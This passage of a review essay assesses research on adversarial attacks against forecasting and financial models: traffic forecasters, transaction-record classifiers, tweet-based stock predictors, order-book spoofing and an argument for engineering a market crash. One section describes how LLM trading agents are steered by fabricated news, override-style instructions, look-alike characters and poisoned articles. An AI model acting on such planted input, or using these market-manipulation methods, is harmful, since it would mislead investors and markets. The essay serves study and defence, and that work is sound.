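The next table shows how much the requirement matters. It gives the percentage rise in mean squared error for TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster, on road traffic data. ADJM is an earlier attack that first predicts whether to push each forecast up or down.

| Attack | Windows may disagree | Windows must agree |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.9 | 3.8 |
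| PGD | 59.6 | 2.8 |
| ADJM | 105.3 | 1.2 |
| Su, Bao and Zhang's attack | – | 15.5 |

Most of the damage from the older attacks came from contradictory changes that no single altered record could contain. The right-hand column is a slightly unfair test of these attacks, because the researchers made the changes consistent by picking one window's change at random for each time step. But even the attack designed to make consistent changes did far less damage than the unrestricted attacks.

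Su, Bao and Zhang repeated the test with four forecasting models. On average, their attack raised the mean squared error by 9.5% on traffic data, 10.9% on measurements from electricity transformers and 25.7% on electricity consumption. The largest rise was 55.6%, for a transformer network on electricity consumption. When they built the changes using one model and tested them on the others, the average rise was between 2% and 8%. The forecasts got worse, but they didn't fail as completely as an ordinary image classifier does under attack.

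The attack also uses information that a live attacker wouldn't have. It chooses the change to each value by adding up gradients from every window that will contain the value, and each gradient depends on the true outcome. With windows of 96 steps and forecasts of the next 96, the last of those outcomes comes 191 steps after the value. Someone tampering with a finished record could do this calculation, but someone altering measurements as they arrive would have to guess the outcomes first. The results are therefore best read as a test of how fragile the forecasting models are.

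### State-space forecasters

A state-space forecaster keeps a short list of numbers, its state, and updates it with each new measurement. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, attacked one called Spacetime. They let the attacker make any change that doesn't set off either of two alarms, rather than limiting the size of the changes. One alarm is a network that reconstructs the incoming data and goes off when the reconstruction is poor. The other compares new measurements with earlier forecasts.

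With the first alarm in place, a gradient attack raised the average error almost sixfold on San Francisco traffic data, from 0.012 to 0.069. It raised the error by 14% on river flow and by only 0.3% on the number of US births. The architecture was the same each time, so vulnerability must depend heavily on the data and on where the alarm is set.

A second attack needs no access to the model. It multiplies the whole window by a constant, chosen to keep the forecast error just below the second alarm's threshold. On the births data, it produced an average error of 922, compared with about 380 for the gradient attack under the same alarm. The gradient attack may have been weak, since its strength depended on the step size. The calculation uses the true future values, so an attacker without the model would still need a good forecast from another source.

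Anand and Pappas also analyse a simplified, linear version of the forecaster, which helps to compare small changes with few changes. Let H be the matrix that turns ℓ past values into the forecasts. Each column of H lists how far the forecasts move when one past value rises by 1. The largest shift that a change of ℓ2 size 1 can cause is σ_max(H), the largest singular value of H, and

σ_max(H) ≤ √ℓ · ‖H‖₁.

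Here ‖H‖₁ is the largest column sum of H, ignoring signs, which is the combined shift from moving the most influential value by 1. If a forecaster reads 84 past hours, an attacker who spreads a change of fixed ℓ2 size over the whole window can shift the forecast at most √84, or about nine, times as much as by putting it all on the best single value. Under an ℓ∞ limit the factor can reach 84, because every value can move by the full amount.

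The analysis also identifies a weakness that image models don't have. To predict further ahead, the forecaster uses its own predictions as inputs, so an early error can grow. An error multiplied by 1.05 at each step is about ten times as large after 48 steps, while one multiplied by 0.95 shrinks to less than a tenth of its original size. In a small experiment with linear forecasters for which this factor was close to 1, adversarial error rose as the forecasts reached further ahead.

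### Foundation models and language models

Time-series foundation models are trained on many data sets so that they can forecast a new series without further training. Zhang and colleagues tested six of them on eight data sets, including weather, sales and solar power. Each model received the last 128 values as input, and the attacker could change the most recent 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them.

The next table gives the lowest and highest scores across the eight data sets, with each score averaged over different limits on the attack. A score of 1 means the error doubled. SimBA is a black-box attack that tries a small change in a random direction, keeps it if the damage grows, and otherwise tries the opposite direction.

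| Model | PGD (white-box) | SimBA (black-box) |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | – | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 0.52 to 2.50 |

TimesFM failed badly under PGD, but no other model's error rose by more than 1.63 times its normal level. SimBA hardly affected UniTS. Broad pretraining alone therefore neither causes nor prevents the weakness.

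Some of the low scores may reflect a poor attack. On all eight data sets, SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did, although PGD had full access to the model. TimeMoE sends each input through only some of its sub-networks, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this switching disrupts the gradient. Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort values into discrete bins, which rules out ordinary gradient attacks, so they have only black-box results.

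The changes weren't tiny either. The limit on the change to each value was between 0.25 and 1 times the variance of the input series, which is 0.25 to 1 standard deviations when the variance is 1. The limit also depends on the data's units. A series with a standard deviation of 10 has a variance of 100, so the lowest setting would allow changes of 25, or 2.5 standard deviations, unless someone rescaled the data first.

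Attackers could move some forecasts toward a chosen target as well as make them less accurate. On TimesFM, PGD closed 58% of the gap to a mirror-image forecast and nearly 80% of the gap to a drifting one. Changing only part of a forecast was much harder. When the target differed from the original forecast only in its last quarter, the attack on TimesFM closed 29% of the gap, while the attacks on TimeMoE and UniTS left the forecasts several times further from the target than before.

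It is unclear whether a longer window makes a model easier to attack. Zhang and colleagues found that extending the window from 128 to 512 values, with half of them open to attack, increased the error under PGD more than sevenfold. But Su, Bao and Zhang found that attacks on a recurrent forecaster became weaker as the window grew from 48 to 120 values. A longer window gives the attacker more values to change but also gives the model more evidence. The two studies used different models, data and limits, so they don't show which effect is usually larger.

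Other researchers have attacked forecasters that they can only query. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, steer forecasters built on language models towards chosen targets without using gradients. *TSFAdv* attacks long-range forecasters by altering the strength and timing of the regular waves that make up a series. Each wave runs through the whole window, so changing one usually alters nearly every time step.

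### Can an attacker change only a few time steps?

In 2022, Wu and colleagues attacked forecasting models by changing only a few time steps. As Su, Bao and Zhang describe it, the method first alters the whole window, then hides each time step in turn to measure how much the forecast depends on it. It keeps the changes at the most important steps and restores the original values at the others.

nVITA, an attack by Chen and colleagues, searches directly for a few changes. Xiao and colleagues explain that it represents an attack on n values as a list of n triples, each with a time step, a column and the size of the change. It improves these lists by differential evolution, which the one-pixel attack also uses on pictures. It needs no gradients, but it may take thousands of rounds.

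To save queries, Xiao and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on nVITA's results. Given a new series, the network predicts which time steps are sensitive and how to change them. They report that the network does damage comparable to nVITA's with far fewer queries to the target model. This suggests that the sensitive steps follow a pattern that a model can learn. But a comparison between two sparse attacks gives little indication of how far either one moves a forecast.

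An attack can also be sparse in the number of series it changes. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) studies models that forecast many related series together. The attacker wants to distort the forecast for one series but may alter only a few of the others. The simpler version of the attack runs PGD on all the series, ranks them by the total size of their changes, and keeps only the changes to the top few. In one example, altering the fifth series shifted the forecast for the first. This threat is realistic where someone controls one sensor but not another. However, the attacker may change every past value of the series they control, so the result isn't evidence that changing a few numbers is enough.

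An attacker can also save effort by choosing when to act. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues ran a real-time attack on forecasts of household electricity use, acting at fewer than 10% of time steps. Their forecaster gives a range as well as a single prediction, and the attack begins when that range is wider than most of the recent ranges. At the attacked steps, the typical error was up to 2.42 times as high as under an attack without selective timing.

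That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of good timing. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues treat a wide range as a sign of confidence, but they also explain that ranges widen when demand is volatile. So the attack may pick moments when the forecast would have been poor anyway, and the results don't include the error at those moments without an attack. The paper also doesn't specify whether each attack alters only the newest measurement or the whole window.

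Other experiments that are described as sparse still change a large share of the window. Zhang and colleagues changed at least 25% of the values, or 32 of 128. In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), a study of energy forecasting, changing 40% of the time steps did nearly as much damage as changing all of them.

There is stronger evidence that many small changes can mislead a time-series model than that a few changes can. Several groups have measured the effect of many small changes on a wide range of models and data sets. The damage to forecasts varies widely and shrinks when the changes must be consistent across windows. For a few changes, there are working search methods but no results like those for images, which show how often a model fails after one, five or ten changes.

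Changing a few values could still be enough to fool some forecasters. Zhang and colleagues found that forecasts are most sensitive to the latest values in the window. A forecaster that relies mainly on its last few readings resembles a linear model with a few large weights, the kind on which sparse attacks work best. An attacker who needs one bad forecast might therefore change only a few values. But newer readings soon replace the altered ones as the latest, so an attacker who wants to keep the forecasts wrong would have to alter new readings as they arrive, until most of the window had changed.

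## Can a few altered values mislead a financial model?

Changing one number seriously impaired at least one small model of a single company's shares. Most other experiments on prices slightly change every value in the input window. The experiments that change only a few items mostly add purchases to bank records or posts to news feeds. In all of these experiments, the attacker alters the model's input and doesn't have to place orders to move the market.

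### One number out of thirty

In *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (2022), Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on Google's daily share prices from 2006 to 2014 and tested it on prices up to 2018. The network takes 30 numbers as input, each the change in price from one day to the next, and outputs "buy" or "sell" based on its prediction of the price in 14 days.

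Their single-value attack changes one of the 30 numbers:

1. Use the gradient to find which direction of change in each number would raise the network's loss.
2. Make 30 copies of the window, each with a different number moved by a fixed amount in that direction.
3. Run the network on all 30 copies and keep the one with the highest loss.

The largest change they allowed was $10.42, or twice the standard deviation of the daily changes. That was roughly 1% to 2% of Google's share price in the test years. For comparison, they ran FGSM, which moved all 30 numbers by up to $4.54 each. The single-value attack did about half as much damage as FGSM to both prediction accuracy and simulated trading profits. Its total change was a thirteenth as large ($10.42 against $136), so the network's output must depend heavily on a few days in each window.

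However, altering one of the network's inputs can require altering several prices. Suppose a share closes at $100, $101, $103 and $102, so the network receives the daily changes 1, 2 and −1. Raising the second number by 10 gives 1, 12 and −1, which corresponds to closing prices of $100, $101, $113 and $112. Every price from that day on is $10 higher. If the attacker instead changed only the third price, to $113, the network would receive 1, 12 and −11, so two of its inputs would change. Unless the altered number is the last in the window, the attacker must therefore either falsify several prices or alter the number after the system has calculated it.

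Like most of the attacks on traffic forecasts, this one alters each window separately, so no single altered record could contain all of its changes. Gallagher and colleagues did not test how much damage the attack would do if each value had to be altered the same way in every window that includes it.

The network also forecast poorly before any attack. Its average loss on the test data was 4.95, and the strongest FGSM attack raised it to 18.72. If the researchers averaged the loss in the usual way, a model that always gave "buy" and "sell" equal probability would score 0.69, so the network was often confident and wrong even before the attack. An attack on a better forecaster would cost more money. When the researchers ran FGSM on the training data, which the network predicted much better, the attack cost more than twice as much as on the test data.

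### One perturbation for every window

An attacker who alters live prices cannot calculate a change for one window before new prices arrive. Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, avoided this problem with a universal perturbation, a single list of changes that the attacker prepares in advance and adds to any window.

They attacked three neural networks (one with ordinary dense layers, one convolutional and one recurrent) that predict whether a share's price will rise or fall over the next five minutes. Each prediction uses 25 minutes of trading data, which the system first condenses into 17 numbers, such as the price trend in each five-minute block. The researchers wanted the networks to predict a rise every time. They built the perturbation from 120 windows, taken from three trading days in January 2018:

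1. Start with a perturbation of zero.
2. Add the current perturbation to a batch of windows and count how many the network labels "rise".
3. If the share is too low, look for the smallest extra change that would make it high enough, and add that to the perturbation.
4. If the perturbation now exceeds its ℓ2 limit, shrink it to fit.
5. Repeat with other batches until the network labels enough of all the windows "rise".

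The perturbations changed prices by about 0.02% on average, which is 27 cents on a share worth $1,100 or 4 cents on one worth $141. The researchers tested them on five stocks over the following six weeks, using equal numbers of windows in which the price rose and fell. With the perturbations added, the networks predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average. Random changes of the same size shifted the share of predicted rises by no more than two percentage points. The attack grew weaker as the weeks passed and was weakest in early February 2018, when the market fell sharply.

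Before the attack, these networks were right about 66% to 68% of the time, while a model that always predicts a rise would be right half the time on this test. The attack removed most of this modest advantage. The greater danger is that the attacker knows in advance what the model will predict and can trade on it.

Many predictions were also unstable without a deliberate attack. In a second test on 15 stocks, random changes of the same size produced a fooling rate of 16% to 18%. Nehemya and colleagues define this rate as the share of windows that the model gets wrong, but the models got about a third wrong on unaltered data, so the figure is probably the share of predictions that changed. If so, many windows were already close to the decision boundary, as expected when the outcome is almost as hard to predict as a coin toss.

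A change of 0.02% in a share's price is about a third of a normal one-minute move, given that a share whose price varies by 20% over a year typically moves by about 0.06% in one minute. This comparison is more relevant than one with the price itself because the models predict from price movements.

The perturbations worked almost as well when the attacker had no access to the target network. Those built on one network made the other two predict a rise in IBM and Apple shares 93% to 95% of the time. This was an easy test of transferability, because all three networks had the same training data and code for condensing the prices. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that the shared code explains the result. A trading firm that prepares its data differently might be harder to fool, while amateurs who copy the same public code could all be vulnerable to one perturbation.

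The attack changes prices throughout the window, not just a few of them. The test used separately sampled windows. In a continuous stream the windows overlap, so applying the perturbation to each one would require different changes to the same minute's price. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one altered stream could keep fooling a model that makes a new prediction every minute.

### Bending a forecast upwards

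Someone who wants to sell a share at a high price needs the forecast to rise, not just to be wrong. *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025) presents two attacks that target the slope of the forecast instead of its error.

The target was N-HiTS, a neural network that combines forecasts made at several time scales. Luszczynski trained it on ten years of daily prices for 360 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and tested it on 72 others. It reads 100 days of prices and forecasts the next 20. The attacks minimise

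c · exp(−t · d · m),

where m is the slope of the forecast, t is +1 for an upward attack and −1 for a downward one, and c and d are positive constants. The loss shrinks as the slope moves in the chosen direction. The general slope attack measures m between the first and last points of the forecast, while the least-squares attack uses the slope of the best-fitting line through all the points.

The table shows average results when each daily price could change by up to 2% of the stock's median price. Slopes are in dollars per day, and the error is the average gap in dollars between the forecast and the real price. BIM is the multi-step version of FGSM.

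| Attack | Slope between end points | Slope of best-fitting line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.034 | 0.022 | 2.15 |
| BIM | 0.035 | 0.024 | 3.38 |
| General slope, up | 0.068 | 0.028 | 2.26 |
| General slope, down | 0.000 | 0.018 | 2.23 |
| Least squares, up | 0.054 | 0.050 | 2.49 |
| Least squares, down | 0.016 | −0.005 | 2.71 |

BIM raised the error by more than half but hardly changed the slope. The general slope attack doubled the slope but raised the error by only 5%, so someone monitoring the model's average error might not notice the attack. With perturbations limited to 0.5% instead of 2%, the general attack still raised the slope by 30%, and the least-squares attack raised it by 34%.

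These attacks can change every price in the window, so they don't show whether changing a few would mislead the model. A 2% change is also not very small for a daily price, since the one stock for which Luszczynski gives a figure typically moved by about 1.6% a day. Still, a network trained to detect the altered series was right only 52% to 56% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The doubled slope is that of a line covering 200 days, not a single 20-day forecast. Luszczynski attacked 300 days of prices at once, made a forecast from each 100-day window, and joined the averaged forecasts into that line. Each price has the same altered value in every window, which makes the attack more consistent than Gallagher's. But the best change to an early price depends on prices months later, so the attack suits someone who can tamper with a stored history rather than a live feed, like the consistent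 attack on traffic forecasts. It also needs full access to the model.

### Adding purchases to a customer's record

Banks also use neural networks on lists of customers' card transactions. An attacker may not need to break into anything to change a list, because a customer can add to it by buying something.

Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, tested this on four data sets from three financial institutions. Each transaction has an amount and a code for the type of merchant, such as a bookshop or a chemist. The models predict the customer's age group, whether the customer will leave the bank, or whether they will default on a loan.

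Merchant codes stand for categories, such as bookshop or chemist, with no values in between, so an attacker can't compute a gradient for the code itself. But the network converts each code into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for which a gradient can be computed. One of the attacks adds random transactions to the end of the record, takes an FGSM step on their embeddings, and replaces each altered embedding with the real merchant code whose embedding is nearest.

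The next table gives results for this attack on recurrent networks. The last two columns show the percentage of predictions that changed, first when the attacker used a surrogate model trained on other customers' data and then when the attacker had the target model.

| Prediction | Average length of record | Accuracy before attack (%) | Transactions added | Changed, using a surrogate (%) | Changed, with full access (%) |
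|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, first data set | 86 | 56 | 4 | 53 | 100 |
| Age group, second data set | 43 | 66 | 4 | 81 | 95 |
| Customer leaves | 48 | 67 | 4 | 54 | 65 |
| Loan default | 268 | 86 | 6 | 56 | 86 |

This is some of the best evidence that a few changes can mislead a financial model. The loan default model was fairly accurate, yet adding six transactions to a record of about 268 changed more than half of its predictions, even though the attacker had only a surrogate model. In a separate test on the first age data set, adding a single transaction changed 80% to 99% of predictions, and a higher spending limit gave no clear advantage, so the amounts mattered little. Four transactions chosen using a surrogate had changed far fewer predictions, so the attacker in this test probably had full access to the model.

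Fursov and colleagues overstate their results when they write that changing no more than two transactions on average fools a model at least 80% of the time. When they used a surrogate model, only one of their attacks reached that rate with two transactions, and only on the second age data set. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, repeats the 80% figure without this qualification.

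The paper also doesn't report how many predictions would change if a customer added random purchases. Fursov and colleagues suspect that recurrent networks give the latest transactions extra weight, so random purchases might change some predictions too. When the surrogate was a convolutional network and the target a recurrent one, adding four transactions changed 70% of predictions on the first age data set but only 20% on the second.

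The added purchases would often look odd, too. On the first age data set, only 11% were of a type the customer had bought before. A customer could still make them, but a bank that looked at the record might question them.

Other researchers have attacked models that detect card fraud. According to Zeng and colleagues, Pandey and colleagues trained a network in 2023 to choose a small set of columns that an attacker could alter to evade detection. Limiting existing black-box attacks to those columns cut the number of queries by about 75%. In another study, a logistic regression caught 92% of frauds before an FGSM attack and 56% after it, and the altered records also fooled a random forest. But a fraudster could not set the altered columns directly, because each combines several original values.

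### One word in a tweet

Some stock predictors use social media posts as well as prices. An attacker can't edit other people's posts but can add new ones. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, copied a tweet about a company, replaced one word with a near-synonym, and added the result as a quote of the original. In their example, the tweet said the company expected details to be "filled in". Changing "filled" to "exercised" switched the prediction from up to down.

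They tested three recurrent models on 88 stocks, using tweets and prices from 2014 to 2016, and attacked only correct predictions. They used continuous weights to choose the tweet and the word, much as sparse PGD chooses pixels. The best attacks reversed 16.8%, 16.4% and 19.7% of the predictions. Quote tweets with a random change reversed 4.5%, 5.1% and 11.9%. Allowing more tweets or more words helped only slightly.

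The attack therefore fails at least four times out of five, but the attacker loses little by failing and gets many chances, because a trader makes many predictions. In a simulation that began with $10,000, the attack left one model's portfolio $3,200 worse off after about two years. The simulation used a single trading strategy, which bought every stock the model predicted would rise and sold it a day later, and it gave the attacker full access to the model. Xie and colleagues note that even the best models of the time predicted daily movements with only about 60% accuracy.

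A one-word change isn't always subtle. "Exercised in" is bad English, and a person reading the tweet would probably notice, even if an automatic filter didn't flag it.

### Trading agents

Newer trading systems buy and sell as well as predict, and some learn to trade by trial and error. Zeng and colleagues describe experiments by Piazza and colleagues on two such agents that traded Bitcoin. Both agents were most sensitive to changes in the latest entries of their price history, which fits the finding that general forecasters depend heavily on recent values. Attacks developed using imitations of the agents also worked on the originals.

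Other agents use a language model to read news and prices and decide what to trade. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested one built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with 15 US stocks. Adding one fabricated item to its news changed the decision 62% of the time on average. Instructions to ignore its rules, a more familiar attack on language models, worked only 14% of the time. Without any false item, the decision stayed the same in all 150 repeated runs.

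Two reports of about 30 words, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, changed the agent's decision for all 15 stocks every time. Adding as many as 240 other headlines did not prevent the change in tests on three of the stocks.

Most of these items are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the change could alter the right answer. Faint noise doesn't change the correct label for a picture of a panda, but selling the shares might be sensible if a chief executive really had been arrested. The agent's mistake is believing the report. One of Wang and Saxena's tests is closer to an adversarial example because it changed only the wording of the claim. Removing the named source, or words such as "breaking", cut the success of the arrest report from 100% to 0%. A few words that add no real evidence can therefore change a trade,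 although the researchers tested each wording of this report on only one stock, with five runs.

Larger models gave only partial protection. Wang and Saxena's five strongest attacks changed 65% of decisions with GPT-4o-mini, 44% with GPT-4o and 45% with GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every false item that carried an explicit warning label, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these rates may not apply to the best agents available now.

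A changed decision doesn't always cost much. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a single false item had little effect on the account's final value, because ordinary market movements outweighed one bad trade. In *AutoRedTrader* (2026), false news changed 26.67% of a Bitcoin-trading agent's decisions but lowered its total return only from 23.50% to 22.27%.

In the attack most like the image experiments, the altered headlines look the same to a human reader. Rizvani and colleagues replaced letters with look-alike characters from other alphabets, or added hidden text, in a single day's headlines. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, these changes fooled FinBERT, a language model for financial text, 67% or 99% of the time, depending on the method. They lowered annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points and by as much as 17.70. The survey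 also describes an attack on agents that set prices, in which a rival shifted the agents' prices by changing how the market data were presented, without changing any of the numbers.

Researchers have also targeted systems in which several language models share the work. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) plants false articles and posts for the agents that gather news. According to Wang and Saxena, it concludes that no arrangement of agents is inherently robust.

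None of these tests measures how many prices an attacker would have to alter to change an agent's trade. *TradeTrap* (2025) includes an attack in which a compromised server replaces real market values with false ones. The server sends false social media posts at the same time, so the attack doesn't isolate the effect of the false values.

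## Could someone produce such an example by trading in a live market?

In the price experiments described so far, researchers edited the data that a model reads. An attacker without access to a trading firm's data could try to change the market itself, so that accurate data fool the firm's model. Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues (2025), in *The Black Tuesday Attack*, call this a realised adversarial example. They illustrate it with a 2016 face-recognition experiment, in which researchers made spectacles with patches of colour that led a model to identify a man wearing them as the actress Milla Jovovich. The spectacles changed what the camera recorded, so the researchers did not have to edit the digital picture.

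### Editing a record and moving a price

Someone who edits a stored record can change any value, including last week's prices, at no cost, while everything else stays the same. A trader can act only in the present, has to pay to trade, and can't stop other people from trading.

Suppose a share trades at $50.00 and the attack needs a price of $50.10 at noon. Changing the price in a data file takes one edit, but to move it in the market, the attacker has to buy all the shares on offer below $50.10. Other traders may react to the purchase, so the price a minute later may not be what the attacker planned.

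Trading does have two advantages for the attacker. A real price reaches every model that uses the market's data, without anyone breaking into a computer. It also has the same value in every input window that includes it, so the contradictions between windows that weakened many attacks on forecasters can't arise.

### Orders as model inputs

A trader can change some inputs without buying anything. An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet, with the price and number of shares for each. Many trading programs read it, and anyone who places an order changes it.

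Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, attacked models that read the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices. The models first combine these into a size-weighted average,

Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ,

where pᵢ is a price and sᵢ is the number of shares at that price. If traders want 1,000 shares at $9.00 and offer 1,000 at $9.02, the average is $9.01. An attacker who offers another 100 shares at $9.02 raises it to about $9.0105, although nobody has traded.

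Each model takes as input 6,000 values of this average, recorded every hundredth of a second for a minute, and predicts whether the average will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The researchers trained three kinds of model on Nasdaq data from 2019: a linear classifier, a neural network with four hidden layers, and a recurrent network.

The attacker could only add whole shares at the twenty listed prices. In the simulation, an added order stays in the book until a trade takes place at its price, and then counts as filled. The attack follows the gradient back through the simulation to the orders. It stops when the prediction becomes wrong or when filling all the orders would cost more than $100,000.

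The next table gives each model's accuracy in per cent. Capital is the average amount needed to fill all the orders in an attack, and the last column compares the attacker's orders with all the shares in the book.

| Share | Model | No attack | Random orders | Chosen orders | Capital | Share of book (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7 | 34.4 | 16.7 | $26,808 | 0.4 |
| Ford | Neural network | 36.6 | 33.1 | 7.2 | $24,055 | 0.4 |
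| Ford | Recurrent | 36.4 | 35.5 | 21.8 | $10,340 | under 0.1 |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.4 | 35.0 | 19.5 | $34,513 | 0.6 |
| General Electric | Neural network | 36.9 | 33.7 | 9.9 | $23,853 | 0.4 |
| General Electric | Recurrent | 35.7 | 33.0 | 20.6 | $12,580 | under 0.1 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2 | 37.5 | 29.0 | $53,805 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia | Neural network | 35.7 | 34.4 | 27.6 | $49,556 | 2.4 |
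| Nvidia | Recurrent | 37.1 | 35.9 | 35.6 | $5,327 | under 0.1 |

The models were barely better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time, though Goldblum and colleagues point out that even profitable models usually beat guessing by only a few percentage points. Still, the attack reversed about 80% of the neural network's correct predictions for Ford, using orders worth 0.4% of the order book. Random orders worth more than $2 million had little effect, so the damage came from the choice of orders, not their size.

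Nvidia was much harder to attack. Its shares cost about $180 at the time, compared with $9 for Ford, and it had about a fifth of Ford's trading volume. Each added share therefore changed the average by a larger amount, and the attack couldn't make the fine adjustments it needed.

The attacks cost less than $1 on average, not counting fees. If an attacker's order is filled, the shares they bought or sold are about as likely to rise in price as to fall within a minute, so a single attack could still lose money.

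These attacks use only a handful of orders, but those orders affect a large part of the model's input. An order that stays in the book for ten seconds appears in 1,000 of the 6,000 input values and changes each one slightly.

### Attacking without knowing the future

Goldblum and colleagues say this first attack poses no real security threat because the attacker has to know the model, the correct answer, and the whole minute of market data before placing the first order. They therefore built a universal perturbation, a fixed schedule of orders that works on many minutes, and aimed it at one chosen prediction. To avoid needing the target model, they designed the schedule on one model and tested it on others.

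The table shows how often each model switched to the chosen label on the Ford data, counting only windows from other classes that the model had classified correctly. The orders made up about 1% of the book.

| Model attacked | Schedule built on linear model (%) | Schedule built on neural network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5 | 11.9 |
| Neural network | 23.8 | 36.1 |
| Recurrent | 31.2 | 40.5 |

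The recurrent network had resisted the gradient attack best, but schedules built on other models fooled it most often. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that its gradients were a poor guide for the earlier attack. A 40% success rate could be useful to someone who can repeat the attack all day. But the rates cover only the windows that the models had classified correctly, about a third of the total, and this test did not compare the schedules with random orders.

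Making the orders less conspicuous made them only a little less effective. Without a penalty on size, one schedule of orders took up 3.8% of the order book and fooled a model on 157 of 341 windows. With the penalty, it took up 0.9% and fooled the model on 123.

To make the model predict a fall, the schedule consists of sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Goldblum and colleagues describe this both as faking downward momentum and as creating a peak or trough from which the model predicts the average will return to normal. The second explanation fits better because sell orders have higher prices than buy orders, so the last batch raises the average.

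Some of the attacks resemble spoofing, in which a trader places orders to fake supply or demand and often cancels them before anyone accepts. The United States banned spoofing in 2010.

### Markets that react

Goldblum and colleagues used recorded data, so no other trader could respond to the new orders. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) tested spoofing in a simulated market where 1,010 automated traders respond. Spoofing made money for the spoofer and harmed the ten traders that predict short-term price moves from the order book. Larger fake orders did more harm, up to a limit, while smaller ones drew less response and earned less. This is a reason to doubt that very small orders would be enough to fool a model in a market that reacts.

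In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023) trained an adversary that could only trade. They criticise earlier studies, including the one by Goldblum and colleagues, for changing entries in a data set. Their adversary and its victim traded in the same simulated market, and the adversary learned by trial and error which trades led the victim to make bad decisions.

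The attack worked against all three trading agents tested, one of which came from an industrial partner. Over a simulated day, the agents' profits fell by an average of 64% to 95%, depending on the agent and the market. Only 10% to 18% of the agents' losses came from trading directly with the adversary, so most of the harm seems to have come from changes in the market data the agents read.

But the attack cost the adversary 14% to 43% of its starting money. Ataiefard and Hemmati conclude that the adversary lost less than its victims, but they compare a share of the adversary's starting money with a share of the victim's profit. If both start with $1 million and the victim would have earned $50,000, losing 90% of that profit costs the victim $45,000, while losing 14% of its starting money costs the adversary $140,000.

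The adversary also saw the victim's decision at each step, which an outsider could rarely do. The experiment didn't test an ordinary trader with the same budget for comparison, so some of the damage might have come from adding any large trader to the market.

### The Black Tuesday argument

Hofweber and colleagues argue that an attacker could use realised examples to crash a whole stock market. The name refers to the crash of October 1929. Their argument has five premises:

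1. Investment firms rely on forecasting models for many trades, and some of these models can trade without human approval.
2. Small changes to a few share prices can make such a model confidently predict a steep fall in a market index.
3. An attacker with enough money can produce those changes by buying and selling shares.
4. Changes designed on the attacker's own model will also fool the firms' models, because all of them learn from similar public data.
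5. The firms then sell, which lowers prices. The fall confirms the forecast and leads to more selling.

They conclude that a state or a large company could plausibly cause a crash this way, although they say its chances of success are hard to judge. They also think an attack on one company's shares would be easier and more likely, because the attacker could profit by betting on the fall beforehand. It is unknown whether the profit would cover the cost.

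Hofweber and colleagues base their argument on earlier studies, each of which supports one part of it under the conditions it studied. They report no experiment of their own, and they did not train a forecasting model, build an adversarial example or estimate what it would cost to move the prices.

The last premise also fits poorly with the definition of an adversarial example, which requires the model's output to be wrong. Here the forecast comes true, and it is wrong only in the sense that the market would not have fallen if nobody had acted on it. Hofweber and colleagues see this as part of the danger, because an accurate forecast gives nobody a reason to suspect the model.

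### Do enough trades follow a forecast?

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reports that firms that trade by algorithm in busy markets already use established machine learning methods, such as decision trees, to improve their predictions. But it adds that trading models that act autonomously did not yet appear to be in widespread use.

That had changed little by June 2026, according to *Agents of change*, a speech by Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability. She said trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly.

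Besides widespread use, the argument requires many firms to respond to the same forecast at about the same time and to sell enough to move an index. A model that predicts the next ten seconds and one that predicts the next month may lead to different trades even when given the same prices. Nobody has published an estimate of how much money firms would move in response to a single false signal.

### Can the price changes be both few and small?

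Hofweber and colleagues rely here on image experiments, especially those of Croce and Hein, and acknowledge that changing fewer pixels means changing each one more.

The image evidence supports changes that are both sparse and faint, but they affect a small percentage of the inputs, which can still be many values. The faintest changes that Shirian and colleagues made to ImageNet pictures covered the equivalent of about 1% of the input values. For a model that reads 100 share prices on each of 100 days, 1% of the inputs would be 100 prices. The percentage for such a model could be higher, since smaller pictures tend to need a larger fraction of their pixels changed.

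An image attacker can also pick whichever pixels are most useful, while a trader can move only the share prices they can afford to move, usually those of smaller companies. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that smaller companies might still matter a great deal to a forecast, but offer no evidence that they do.

None of the financial experiments produced a confident prediction of a crash by slightly changing a few prices. Gallagher and colleagues made one large change, while Nehemya and colleagues and Luszczynski changed prices throughout the window.

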